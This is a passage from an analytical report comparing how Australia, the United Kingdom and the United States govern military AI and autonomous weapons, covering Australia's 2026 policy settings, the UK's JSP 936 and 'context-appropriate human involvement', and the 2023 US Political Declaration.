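| Four 10% checks with the same 5% risk, plus a fifth 10% check that uses its own evidence | 0.50% |

Making every check ten times better removes almost none of the remaining faults, because nearly all of them come from the evidence the checks share. One mediocre check that uses its own evidence removes about nine-tenths of them.

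The system of control is vulnerable to this problem because its stages build on one another. According to Sanders, the Article 36 reviewer relies on testing data and information from the developers. Instructors are likely to base the manual on the same results, and the commander relies on the manual. If the contractor ran every trial in dry weather and the munition confuses radars in rain, the lawyer, the instructor and the commander can all work carefully and still approve a rainy mission, because the four layers of control depend largely on the same set of trials.

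The after-action evaluation adds new evidence because it examines what the weapon actually hit, but it comes too late for anyone harmed by the first strike. Defence could get some of the same benefit earlier by having a separate team run its own trials in the theatre where the force will operate, with weather and civilian radars that the contractor did not choose. None of the nine stage names requires such a team. The number of stages is therefore a poor measure of how well a weapon is controlled, unless it is also known where each stage gets its facts.

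### The policy settings of March 2026

Australia took seven years to follow the working paper with a public policy on the military use of AI. The Australian Department of Defence was still working on one when a parliamentary committee examined the subject, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*. RAND Australia, a research organisation, warned the committee that the technology would meanwhile advance "at lightning pace". Defence released its short *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) in March 2026, according to Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026).

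The settings implement several international commitments, including the 2023 US Political Declaration. They require Defence to use AI lawfully, to follow principles on matters such as accountability and reliability, and to apply controls in proportion to the risk. Duties run from research to decommissioning and include an evaluation after use. This is recognisably the same approach as the "system of control", although the settings do not use that term.

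The settings are broader than the 2019 paper in that they cover AI in office work as well as in combat. They explicitly include "frontier models", the most capable general-purpose models. As early as 2017, Australia told the GGE that private companies were taking the lead from governments (Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva, *LAWS GGE 13-17 November 2017*, 2017). The settings are also narrower than the 2019 paper, since they exclude autonomous weapons without AI, such as simple mines. The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cyber operations, follows its own framework.

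The main innovation is the Accountable Officer, an identifiable Defence official who answers for an AI capability in its current state. The role passes to someone else as the capability moves through its life cycle, for example from acquisition into service. Before the handover, the outgoing officer must document the system's risks, limitations and controls, accept them, and communicate them to the successor. Defence must also document the transfer. An officer may delegate authority but remains accountable, and everyone who worked on the system remains accountable for their own contribution.

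For the radar munition, the official in charge of development would have to record that nobody had tested it in rain. The official who brings it into service would receive that warning in writing and could restrict its use or order more trials. If neither acted on the warning and the munition later struck a weather radar in a storm, investigators could use the records to trace what happened. The 2019 guiding principles did not require such records.

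Defence calls for layers of policies, processes, training and procedures at every stage. These include testing and evaluation, reviews after incidents, and a clear chain of custody for AI within Defence. The Accountable Officer must ensure that the system has a suitable "control model", which describes how people and the AI interact and how people exercise control while the system operates. Examples are human–machine teaming, machine–machine teaming, and direct human oversight, in which a person approves or supervises what the system does. The officer chooses a model based on the technology's purpose, capabilities and limitations, and must ensure that users receive suitable training.

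### How well the settings answer the criticisms

The settings deal best with the diffusion of responsibility. An official who has signed for a system's known weaknesses will find it hard to claim that they were someone else's concern. But it is unclear who would answer for a particular strike. Defence's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who provide and maintain equipment rather than direct attacks. However, *From hardware to algorithms* (Veñegas, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Defence's chief data officer and AI strategist discussed keeping commanders accountable for outcomes. The two ideas are compatible if the capability manager answers for the munition and the commander for its use. But a strike can go wrong because a commander used a flawed munition in a place where the flaw mattered, and the settings do not specify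 how to divide accountability in that case.

The requirements for a named officer and a written handover partly answer the charge of redescription, because they are new and someone can check whether Defence has met them. Legal reviews should also start earlier, because personnel must seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity on whether an Article 36 review is necessary and at what stage or stages. The Conversation's *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) praised this as a mandate for legal reviews of AI in weapons, which few states have adopted. That slightly overstates the policy, which requires advice on whether to hold a review, but seeking advice early is still better than holding one review at the end.

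The settings do not supply the missing legal standards. They contain no acceptable error rate, no method for setting one, and no list of decisions that only people may make. They also set no minimum level of human control, since an Accountable Officer could choose machine–machine teaming for a weapon if it seemed appropriate. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* recommends that Australia take the more definite step of declaring publicly that it will not automate certain decisions, much as the United States and China have affirmed that humans will make the final decisions on nuclear weapons. That would partly answer Sanders's question about which judgements a state may delegate.

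The handover rules help with shared faulty evidence only if somebody has noticed the fault. An officer can pass on a known weakness, but if the original trials missed the radar munition's problem with rain, even a fully documented handover will repeat the mistake. Parliamentary committees, the Auditor-General and others provide outside oversight. They can examine Defence's performance and some of its programmes, but they are unlikely to test the munition in rain.

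Outside commentators mostly welcome the policy but doubt its implementation. The Conversation found little on how the services would carry it out or test military AI, or who would monitor compliance, and said it read more like a statement of intent. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force*, an article about electronic warfare, supports the risk-based approach and describes the inclusion of frontier models as more forward-looking than many allied policies. It expresses less confidence that the duties on traceability and accountability will work in practice. It also notes that the US Army has replaced detailed specifications for electronic warfare with a broad description of need that companies can meet in different ways.

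That tension is greater for frontier models. Under the settings, AI must perform reliably "against well-defined use cases", and the relationship between its inputs and outputs must be traceable. The first requirement suits a munition that looks for radars, but a model that a company trained for almost any task has no list of defined use cases until Defence writes one, and the settings do not specify how long or detailed that list must be. Tracing how a very large neural network reached a particular answer is harder still. The chain of custody applies only "within Defence", so it does not cover the company's training and testing, and no Accountable Officer was in post when the company made decisions about them.

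A similar gap exists at the other end of the life cycle. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, endorses the policy but finds that the ADF's doctrines on targeting and on the law of armed conflict have not caught up with it. In the article's example, a soldier has seconds to authorise a strike recommended by a coalition partner's AI tool, and neither doctrine yet specifies what standard applies to that soldier.

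## The United Kingdom's context-appropriate human involvement

The United Kingdom, like Australia, holds that people control a weapon throughout its life. Australia listed the stages, whereas Britain relies on the standard that a weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". The British government has explained at some length what the phrase covers but has declined to say how much involvement is enough.

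### From touchpoints to a standard

The UK set out its position in a paper for the GGE's August 2018 session. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will lists the paper in *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* as *Human Machine Touchpoints*, on control over "weapon development and targeting cycles". Developing a weapon takes years, while commanders repeat the targeting cycle in every operation. The UK also wanted the chair's "sunrise" diagram to include national policy as a stage, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

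A second British paper, on "the human role in autonomous warfare", followed in 2020. Campaigners responded in a letter published by Article 36. They shared the government's reasons for keeping human control, to assign responsibility and preserve dignity, but feared that the British version might focus too heavily on early research and development. The Ministry of Defence (2021) replied that its weapons would always operate under human control and that none would be "capable of attacking targets without this".

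The UK's definition of an autonomous weapon at the time made that promise easy to keep. Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* criticised the UK for counting a weapon as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent". No existing machine could do this, so the definition left out the weapons that engineers were close to building.

The government dropped that definition in June 2022, when the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) introduced the present standard of "context-appropriate human involvement". The draft CCW rules later included a similar phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

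### What "context" and "involvement" cover

The UK government gave its fullest explanation of "context-appropriate" in February 2024, when it answered a House of Lords committee that had studied AI in weapons. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) listed five factors: the purpose of use, the physical and digital environment, the likely threats, the risks in how the system behaves, and the applicable regulations. The United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, from the same year, added time. These factors are supposed to shape the type and timing of human involvement.

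"Involvement" means that authorised and suitably qualified people exercise judgement to "influence, direct or limit" what the system does. They may do so before use (through policy, testing and training), during use (by choosing targets, setting parameters and monitoring), or after use (through investigations and updates).

Under the 2022 policy, people can be involved by supervising a system in real time or by setting its operating parameters in advance. The Ministry of Defence gave the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, which may need defences that open fire faster than a person could react. A missile at five times the speed of sound covers about 1.7 kilometres a second, so a crew that detects it 30 kilometres away has less than 18 seconds, and the interceptor needs some of that time. The crew therefore has to make its main decisions earlier, such as when to switch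 the system on, which speeds and headings count as a threat, and into which part of the sky it may fire. Under the British policy, an engineer who designs the system so that it cannot fire at slow objects is also involved.

For air defence, the standard of context-appropriate human involvement describes what the navy already did. Watts told the Lords committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that air defence systems had protected British forces within set limits for decades.

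The UK is clearer than most states about who is accountable for the result. In its *UK Intervention* on accountability, delivered at the GGE in 2023, it said that its armed forces build in accountability measures from the first concept onwards, but that operators and commanders are accountable after deployment. It later added that the life-cycle approach does not shift command accountability to developers. The ministry's task is to write a specification good enough for the user to rely on the product.

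This partly addresses Richard Moyes's fear that armed forces would spread responsibility until no one bore it, but it increases the opposite risk, that an operator takes the blame for a flaw only the developer could have found. Britain guards against that risk by writing a specification and testing the product against it. This safeguard is weak when the developer built the product before the ministry wrote a specification.

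### What the UK rules out and what it leaves undefined

The UK has no "fully autonomous" weapons, does not intend to develop any, and thinks no other state should. Its 2024 submission explains "fully autonomous" as operating without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. A loitering munition that finds and destroys a radar with nobody watching is normally called an autonomous weapon in Geneva, but British policy would treat it as "fully autonomous", and so rule it out, only if the people who set its limits did too little for the circumstances.

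The Lords committee recommended defining "fully autonomous" in a way close to the usual Geneva meaning, as any weapon that, once activated, can choose and attack targets with lethal force by itself. The UK Government refused. It feared that campaigners would base a ban on any official definition, and it called such a ban a threat to British defence interests at a time of Russian aggression. It also objected that such a definition covers what a system could do but not the controls on it. A ban based on the definition might include a weapon that commanders never allow to act autonomously.

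The second reason is partly persuasive, since the same launcher can be harmless or reckless to use depending on its settings. But it is awkward for a government that had promised in 2021 that no British weapon would be *capable* of attacking without human control. A year earlier, the UK had also sponsored draft articles at the GGE, with the United States and others, that contained almost the same definition, as Minor notes in *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*. The government was evidently willing to use the definition in international negotiations but not to adopt it at home.

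The United Kingdom has been just as reluctant to say how much human involvement is needed. Its *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) document* (2022) proposed that states write a manual on applying IHL at each stage of a weapon's life, much as the Tallinn Manual does for cyber operations. The outline includes good questions, such as what failure rate is acceptable and where human control must be present or absent. The UK left the answers to the group, and in 2024 it was still urging the group to take up the manual.

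The outline is more definite about the law, where the UK came closest to describing a minimum level of human involvement. Distinction requires "situational judgement", and proportionality requires whoever decides on an attack to understand its context and object. A strict reading of these requirements would rule out releasing a munition for many hours over a place the commander knows little about. The UK has never presented these requirements as the content of its own standard.

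In September 2022 the government was asked in Parliament how it planned to elaborate the concept to give officers guidance on acceptable weapons, practices and uses. Baroness Goldie, replying for the ministry, said that officials and military colleagues were "currently exploring processes" for delivering the policy, and that this work would include "further elaboration of the concept of 'context appropriate human involvement'". For particular weapons, she pointed to the Article 36 reviews, in which serving military lawyers assess a weapon and their findings inform the instructions for its use. She thus told officers where to look for the limits on a weapon, but left them to work out how much human involvement a given use required.

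### Does the phrase set a minimum?

The UK Stop Killer Robots campaign's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"* welcomed the end of the old definition and the recognition that there was a line autonomous weapons should not cross, but objected that context-appropriate human involvement "could mean almost anything". The policy did not limit how long or over how wide an area a weapon could operate, require users to understand what would trigger it, or address whether machines were allowed to fire on people.

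Minor turned these gaps into questions for the government. The first three were whether a system may identify people as targets by their biometrics, whether what it counts as a target may change after activation without a person certifying the change, and whether people may use it without knowing what else it could mistake for a target. Minor also asked whether users should set the number of strikes in an attack, and whether they must make their legal judgement close enough to a strike for it to fit the circumstances.

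The Lords committee was more sympathetic to the ministry. It accepted that the concept was hard to define, and that anyone setting a minimum would have to weigh the system's complexity, the operator's training, and where, when and for how long the system would run. But it wanted human control at every stage, especially in selecting and attacking targets.

The government replied that controls must vary with the weapon and its use, but that the requirement of lawful and ethical effect is "immutable". The fixed minimum therefore applies to the result, not to the amount of human involvement. The United Kingdom gave the UN a fuller version, saying that involvement must produce meaningful human control, sufficient to meet its policies, its ethical principles and IHL. In its 2023 statement to the GGE, *Risk mitigation and confidence-building measures*, the United Kingdom argued that rules have to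 suit the technology and how it is used, which is one reason it prefers shared good practice to a new treaty.

The British argument is sound as an objection to a single fixed level of human involvement. If a person had to approve every shot, the ship in the ministry's example would probably sink, and a rule loose enough to save the ship would allow far too much in a city. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who criticize the British approach, also find that single formulas are either too permissive or too restrictive. They proposed a strict default with agreed exceptions, which shows that a government can reject one universal level and still commit itself to minimums.

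The reply also leaves most of Minor's questions unanswered, because Minor does not ask for a person to approve every shot. One proposal is that users should control the area and duration of an attack so that they can fulfil their legal duties. The area could be a wide stretch of open sea for a frigate and two streets for an army patrol. The government could agree to this without losing the ship's defences. It has already promised to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, which is a rule that applies in every context.

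A minimum defined by results also gives little help to an officer planning an attack. Investigators can assess afterwards whether the attack was lawful, but the officer has to judge beforehand whether the human involvement will be enough. The British standard lists factors to consider without indicating when involvement would be insufficient.

The Ministry of Defence could have tested its policy on autonomous weapons on a well-informed critic, because Moyes, Article 36's managing director, sat on its AI Ethics Advisory Panel. But the ministry recorded that the panel had played no part in that policy. The government later told the Lords that the subject was already within the panel's remit.

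### One weapon, two uses

The table applies the British factors to two invented uses of a launcher for small guided missiles. The launcher has a radar, a camera, and software that can fire by itself when an object matches a target profile. The navy fits it to a frigate to stop incoming missiles. The army then mounts the same launcher on a truck, with a new target profile, to look for armoured vehicles on the roads outside a town.

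| | On the frigate | Near the town |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop a missile already heading for the ship | Destroy vehicles that may pose no immediate threat |
| Surroundings | Open sea, hardly any civilians | Farm traffic, buses, families leaving the town |
| Time to decide | Seconds | Usually minutes |
| A likely mistake | Firing at a friendly aircraft | Firing at a bus |
| Involvement that would probably be enough | The crew sets the limits, switches the system on and can stop it | A person checks each vehicle before launch |

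The UK government has said that fighting at sea or high-speed air defence might justify more autonomy than a complex urban environment. The army therefore cannot copy the navy's settings and claim to have followed the policy. This makes the UK standard more definite than the 2019 guiding principle, under which states are only asked to consider the context.

Suppose two army commanders use the launcher near the town. One has an operator confirm every vehicle on camera. The other expects the enemy to jam the video link, so he or she lets the launcher fire unsupervised for thirty minutes, with up to three missiles, within two square kilometres around a road where a drone saw only military traffic that morning. Both have weighed all the factors, and both can call their involvement appropriate to the context. British policy accepts control through preset limits and does not restrict it to the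 sea.

Whether the second attack is lawful depends on IHL, especially on how well the commander can foresee who will use that road in the next half hour. The British standard does not help answer that question. One of Minor's proposals would settle it by barring the use of any system that will target both certain civilian and certain military objects in places where the two are mixed. If the launcher sometimes mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle, and buses may use the road, the second commander could not switch it on. The enemy could then protect its vehicles by driving them among buses. A ministry might reasonably want to keep the decision open for that reason, but officers and Parliament could at least see that it had made that choice.

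The frigate can also be a difficult case. Someone has to notice when settings that were safe in open ocean become unsafe, which may happen within a few hours if the ship sails into a strait beneath an airline route.

### How JSP 936 turns the phrase into duties

The Ministry of Defence published the promised elaboration two years after Goldie's answer, in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. It is a directive to everyone in the ministry who develops or uses AI. In it, "must" marks a compulsory duty and "should" marks a step recommended as good practice.

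The central duty of staff is to set out, for every agreed context of use, where people exercise context-appropriate involvement and who is ultimately responsible and accountable. If the context changes, they must re-examine the control. The army would therefore need its own statement for the launcher, and the navy might need a second one for the strait. Staff must also define the conditions in which the AI works acceptably, limit its behaviour (by area, time or function), and monitor the surroundings for any departure from those conditions, so someone would be responsible for noticing the airline route.

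Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that the organisation's projects have proper assurance. When a system passes from development into service, the receiving officer, much like Australia's Accountable Officer, must understand and accept the risk. Each organisation's board must also send the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, a yearly statement of ethical assurance backed by evidence that auditors can check.

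Projects also need a rating for ethical risk, which combines likelihood and impact and determines who approves them:

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | Oversight at the level of the whole ministry, for example by its investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project |

The rating can understate the danger because it measures the risk that remains if the controls, including human involvement, work as intended. Suppose the launcher picks the wrong vehicle once in 20 detections, and the project team assumes that the operator will catch 95% of these mistakes. That leaves one wrong strike in 400 detections. If a tired operator catches only half, the rate is one in 40, ten times as high. An optimistic assumption about the operator can therefore send a dangerous project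 to a more junior level for approval.

JSP 936 goes some way towards the legal standards that Sanders found missing in Australia. Staff must set performance targets for the context of use. Where AI replaces a human decision, they must consider whether the existing level of performance is still acceptable, and may then aim for results at least as good. Under that target, if trained crews misidentify one vehicle in fifty, the launcher could misidentify no more than that. The Australian settings lack such a method for setting a numerical standard. However, the army must know how often its crews are wrong to use this method, and a machine can match their average error rate while making all its mistakes in one kind of weather.

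The ministry declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because compliance depends on how a system does something, not what it does. It thought staff could probably find a responsible way to deliver most concepts. Campaigners for a ban on weapons that target people want systems prohibited on the basis of what they do, which is inconsistent with this reasoning.

Outsiders will also find it hard to check how staff apply the directive. Its second part, which contains the toolkit for rating ethical risk, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a training tool made with the ministry's research laboratory. The ministry described the first part as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

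### Suppliers and frontier models

JSP 936 deals with companies more directly than the 2019 principles or the Australian settings do. The ministry must have as much confidence in AI from outside as in AI it develops itself. Staff must make suppliers demonstrate their competence and give a convincing argument for any third-party software in the product. The origin of all data used to train and test the product must also be assured and documented. The directive covers decision-support tools and large language models used in personnel work, but not low-risk office software.

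The launcher's manufacturer could probably comply, since it would have collected its pictures of vehicles for that purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model would struggle, because it may have trained the model on much of the public internet, may not be able to trace every source, and may regard what it does know as a trade secret. The Lords committee had already warned that the ministry might be unable to inspect the training data of third-party models.

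JSP 936 says that ministry teams may have to build extra capacity to make up for evidence that a supplier cannot provide, and that they must not adopt the AI if too much uncertainty remains. But it says only that contracts "should consider" access to the supplier's data and algorithms. If the contract leaves out that access, the ministry has to rely on its own tests, which can show how the model behaves on the chosen tasks but not what went into it.

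Since 2024 the ministry has worked to implement the directive. The UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reported that every major organisation had its responsible officer by 2025. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a newer handbook for practitioners that follows the stages of the AI life cycle. Version 1.1, from November 2024, appears to be the latest public text of JSP 936. The ministry committed to reviewing it at least every two years, so a review was due by about November 2026.

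Meanwhile the ministry's leaders have called for speed. In the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a June letter to staff, the defence secretary and senior colleagues said they wanted frontier models available as soon as possible at every level of classification. They also announced a taskforce whose work includes AI-enabled swarms of uncrewed systems. They promised to develop the ministry's legal and ethical framework for AI but did not mention human involvement.

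The letter also says the ministry will explore, with the government's AI Security Institute, ways to evaluate any model from any supplier quickly and for any task. This could give the ministry evidence that does not come from the developer, which it badly needs. The ministry also plans to work with the US government to gain access to American frontier models, but needing that help leaves it poorly placed to demand the models' training records.

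## The 2023 US Political Declaration

Australia and the United Kingdom each explained how they govern their own armed forces. In February 2023 the United States published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of practices that it wanted other governments to adopt too. It published the list outside the CCW, at a summit on military AI in The Hague, so no opponent could block the text. The United States then revised the list with allies, and governments have endorsed the version it issued that November.

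The Declaration is not legally binding. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that it neither changes nor adds to the legal duties of the endorsing states. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped to develop the Declaration, and Jenks advises the US Army on the law of war. They describe its scope as much wider than that of the Geneva talks. A "military AI capability" can be a weapon or software that combines intelligence reports, recommends decisions, runs the payroll or helps to choose whom to promote. A program that only proposes targets therefore comes under the Declaration, although the definitions used in Geneva exclude it.

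### Human judgement instead of human control

The Declaration grew out of a view the United States had already set out in Geneva and in its own rules. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current public text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect three weeks before the summit in The Hague. Its central rule requires engineers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

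The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the GGE, explains the reasoning behind that rule. A weapon should do what its commander intends and avoid an "unintended engagement", in which force harms people or objects that the operators did not mean to target, or causes more civilian damage than the law and the commander's orders and intent allow. Even a strike on an authorised target can be unintended if the facts have changed, for example because the two sides have agreed a ceasefire. The directive therefore requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time the commander intended, or else to break off or request further human input.

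This rule would partly help with the hypothetical munition that searches a valley for radars. If the planners needed the radar destroyed within an hour, the munition could not search for longer than that. But if, after forty minutes, the commander cancelled the flight that the munition was protecting, the time limit would still allow it to search for another twenty.

The same paper separates judgement from control. An operator may control every function of a weapon yet exercise hardly any judgement, by reflexively pressing a button to approve whatever the machine recommends. Conversely, taking control away from a person can serve that person's intentions. The US Air Force has a system that takes control of an aircraft about to fly into the ground and gives control back to the pilot once the danger has passed. The pilot loses control for a few seconds but avoids a crash, as he or she intended.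 The United States made the same argument about homing missiles and the SMArt 155, an anti-tank artillery shell that finds its own targets, saying that sensors give an army more control over where force lands.

That is a strong argument against anyone who equates control with manual steering. It is much weaker against most supporters of *meaningful* human control, who want an informed decision near the use of force and would agree that the person pressing the button has not made one. The American standard also has the same weakness as the British one, since the paper describes "appropriate" as a flexible term with no fixed level. The United States openly described the directive's wording as a deliberate decision to permit weapons programmed to make "decisions" related to targeting.

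A second paper, the United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), deals with the hardest case, in which the commander activates a weapon without knowing of any particular target. Examples include a system that protects a vehicle by shooting down incoming rockets and a field of anti-tank mines in a mountain pass. The US holds that a commander can still comply with the law in such cases. The commander must intend to strike only military objectives, have good reason to think the system reliably identifies them, and judge that the expected civilian harm would not be excessive. The commander should also take feasible precautions, such as warning civilians, monitoring the weapon, and fitting it with a self-destruct mechanism.

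The ICRC would accept much of this, but it disagrees with the United States about when the legal duties apply. The ICRC says an attack begins when someone activates the weapon. The United States replied that activation alone might not be an attack, and that different members of a command may fulfil different duties. Under the ICRC's reading, most of the duties fall on one person at one moment. The American reading makes it easier to spread them across a headquarters and over a period of hours. That suits a life-cycle account, but it also makes it harder to say who should have noticed the bus.

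The 2019 paper also contains a warning that later became one of the Declaration's measures. If a missile was built and tested to home in on a launcher that an operator has already chosen, using it to search for launchers nobody has seen may expose problems that the tests could not have revealed.

In both papers the United States relied on testing, training and legal review. In the 2018 paper it rejected new international standards because they were likely to become obsolete soon after states agreed on them, and it wanted governments to compare their practices instead. The United States has continued to object to "human control" in the negotiations on draft CCW rules, and the Declaration is in effect its alternative.

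### What the November text contains

The November 2023 text has ten measures, lettered A to J, each beginning "States should". They are easiest to judge against a concrete system, such as army software that labels vehicles in drone video for an analyst and that engineers retrain every week on new footage.

Under Measure H, military AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and engineers should design it for them. Steene and Jenks reason that the vaguer the intended use, the more likely the system is to act in unintended ways. "Labelling vehicles in daytime video over open country" is a well-defined use, while "supporting targeting" is not, although the Declaration contains no test that would exclude it. An agent that accepts any instruction fits this measure badly unless someone restricts what people may ask of it.

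Most of the other measures depend on this one. Under measure I, states should test the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI capabilities "within their well-defined uses" and across the whole life cycle. If the army has defined the use as daytime video, testers know which footage to collect, and an officer who wants to use the software at night knows the results do not apply. Testing should also be stricter where failure would do more damage, so Steene and Jenks would expect far less testing of payroll software than of a program that labels possible targets.

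Measure I also covers systems that learn in use or receive continuous updates. States should ensure, for example by monitoring, that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Monitoring can easily miss such degradation if the checks are too small. Suppose the software must rarely label an ambulance as a military truck, and one week's retraining raises the rate of this mistake from under 1% to 5%. If staff check the new version on 20 pictures of ambulances, the chance that they see no mistake is about 36% (0.95^20). With 100 pictures, it falls to 0.6%. The Declaration sets no sample size, and probably no general text could, so a state can claim to follow the measure with either number.

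The army must also know that a new version exists. This is simple if its own engineers do the retraining. But if a company runs the model on its own servers, the company may replace it on a schedule that suits its other customers, and the monitoring can begin only when the company tells the army.

Measure F is the most awkward measure for commercial suppliers. Under it, developers should use methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that are "transparent to and auditable by" the relevant defence personnel. The auditor has to be able to examine how the developer made the system, so good test results alone would not satisfy the measure. For the vehicle software, an auditor might find that all the training pictures of ambulances came from one country, which would explain the software's mistakes in other countries. The developer of a general-purpose model may not have complete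 records to show an auditor, a difficulty that Britain's JSP 936 also raises. Steene and Jenks say the measure does not call for audits by anyone outside the defence establishment, so parliaments, journalists and other endorsing states gain nothing from it.

Under measure G, people who use a system or approve its use should be trained to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make "context-informed judgments" and resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and agree with it without thinking. Steene and Jenks expect this understanding to reduce the bias, and it should, up to a point. An analyst who knows that the software confuses ambulances with trucks will look twice if there is time. But an analyst with 300 labels to approve in an hour has 12 seconds for each, however well trained. The number of analysts and the speed of the work therefore matter as well,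 and measure G does not address them.

Measure C provides for senior officials to oversee systems with "high-consequence applications", including weapons. It covers development and deployment but not use, which Steene and Jenks assign to the measures on law, care and training. Their template is Directive 3000.09, under which senior officials review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the forces receive them. A ministry that buys a finished commercial model cannot review the model itself before its development.

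The US deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Outsiders cannot easily tell how much reviewing takes place. When campaigners asked in January 2023 how the Pentagon had used the process, officials said they could not comment on specific weapons.

Under Measure J, states should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. Steene and Jenks give the example of automatic monitoring on space rockets, which can destroy a stray rocket faster than a person could. Switching off the vehicle software helps less, because by the time somebody notices the mistake with ambulances, the wrong labels may already be in a target list, a briefing and another unit's database. To undo the harm, the army would need to know where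 each label went, so it must design the system to track them.

The remaining measures are more general. States should adopt the principles in their armed forces (A), take steps "such as legal reviews" to ensure lawful use (B), minimise unintended bias (D), and see that the relevant personnel exercise appropriate care (E). Measure B also encourages states to consider using AI to protect civilians better. Measure D covers only unintended bias because some bias is deliberate, as when an army wants its promotion software to favour people who speak foreign languages.

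The measures cover the early and middle stages of the life cycle better than the 2019 guiding principle does, and some are specific enough that a state could fail to meet them. A ministry that cannot say what its software is for does not meet measure H, and one that cannot examine how a supplier trained it does not meet measure F. But none of the measures requires a human decision about a particular attack, which is the minimum that critics in Geneva had asked for.

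### From February to November

The February version used stronger language on that point. The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) opens with almost the same paragraph as the later text, but its measures differ in several places.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | People keep control of and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | No such measure |
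| Human judgement | Personnel exercise appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Personnel exercise appropriate care |
| Auditing | Methods, data and documents are auditable | They are transparent to and auditable by relevant defence personnel |
| Switching off | Engineers build in the ability to detect problems and disengage | This ability is one example of an appropriate safeguard |
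| Life cycle | States apply the measures across the life cycle | States apply them at relevant stages throughout the life cycle |
| Automation bias | Not mentioned | Training should reduce it |
| Law | AI in armed conflict must comply with IHL | All military use must comply with applicable international law |

The nuclear measure was the only one in which the United States had used the words "human control", a phrase it resisted in Geneva. Most governments the United States hoped would join have no nuclear weapons, which may be why the measure was removed. The United States and China later affirmed that humans would make the final decisions on nuclear weapons, so the removal did not signal a change in American nuclear policy. But it left the declaration with no measure requiring human control over a particular decision, however well the system was designed and tested.

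The change on human judgement matters more for conventional weapons. The February text said states should ensure that people *exercise* appropriate judgement in developing, deploying and using military AI. The November text dropped the directive's phrase and mentioned judgement only in the measure on training. An army that trained its analysts well but gave them four seconds for each target would have trouble meeting the February wording, but could argue that it met the November wording because the analysts understand the system. Steene and Jenks read the training measure more strictly, as requiring personnel to make context-informed judgements. That reading is sensible, but a government that wanted to avoid it could point out that the February text had said so more directly.

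Some of the November changes improved the declaration. It now addresses automation bias, a real danger with decision-support systems, and its wider reference to international law covers uses of AI outside armed conflict. The endorsing states also promised to "release appropriate information" about how they implement the measures. Overall, though, the revisions moved towards a text that more governments could sign without changing their practices much.

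### Who endorsed it

Steene and Jenks report that 32 states had endorsed the declaration when Vice President Kamala Harris announced the endorsements on 1 November 2023. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reports that the State Department counted 47 about two weeks later. By late 2024 the number was just under sixty.

The list of endorsing states issued by the U.S. State Department (2023) in November included the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye. Most of the large armed forces on it belong to American allies. It also included Ireland, which favours binding rules on autonomous weapons and could endorse the Declaration without giving up that position, because the text is without prejudice to discussions elsewhere. China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel were absent, and Ukraine was also absent at that point. China and Russia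 have not joined since. Unlike the CCW, the Declaration therefore does not bring together the main military rivals, although they agree on little at the CCW.

### The Declaration and the directive since 2025

The endorsing states held their first meeting in March 2024. The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, does not appear to have withdrawn from the Declaration but has given it little visible attention. The main statement of the new policy, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026 and does not mention the Declaration.

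In the memorandum, President Trump told the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. This put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published it by early December. If it has not, the January 2023 text remains the public rule.

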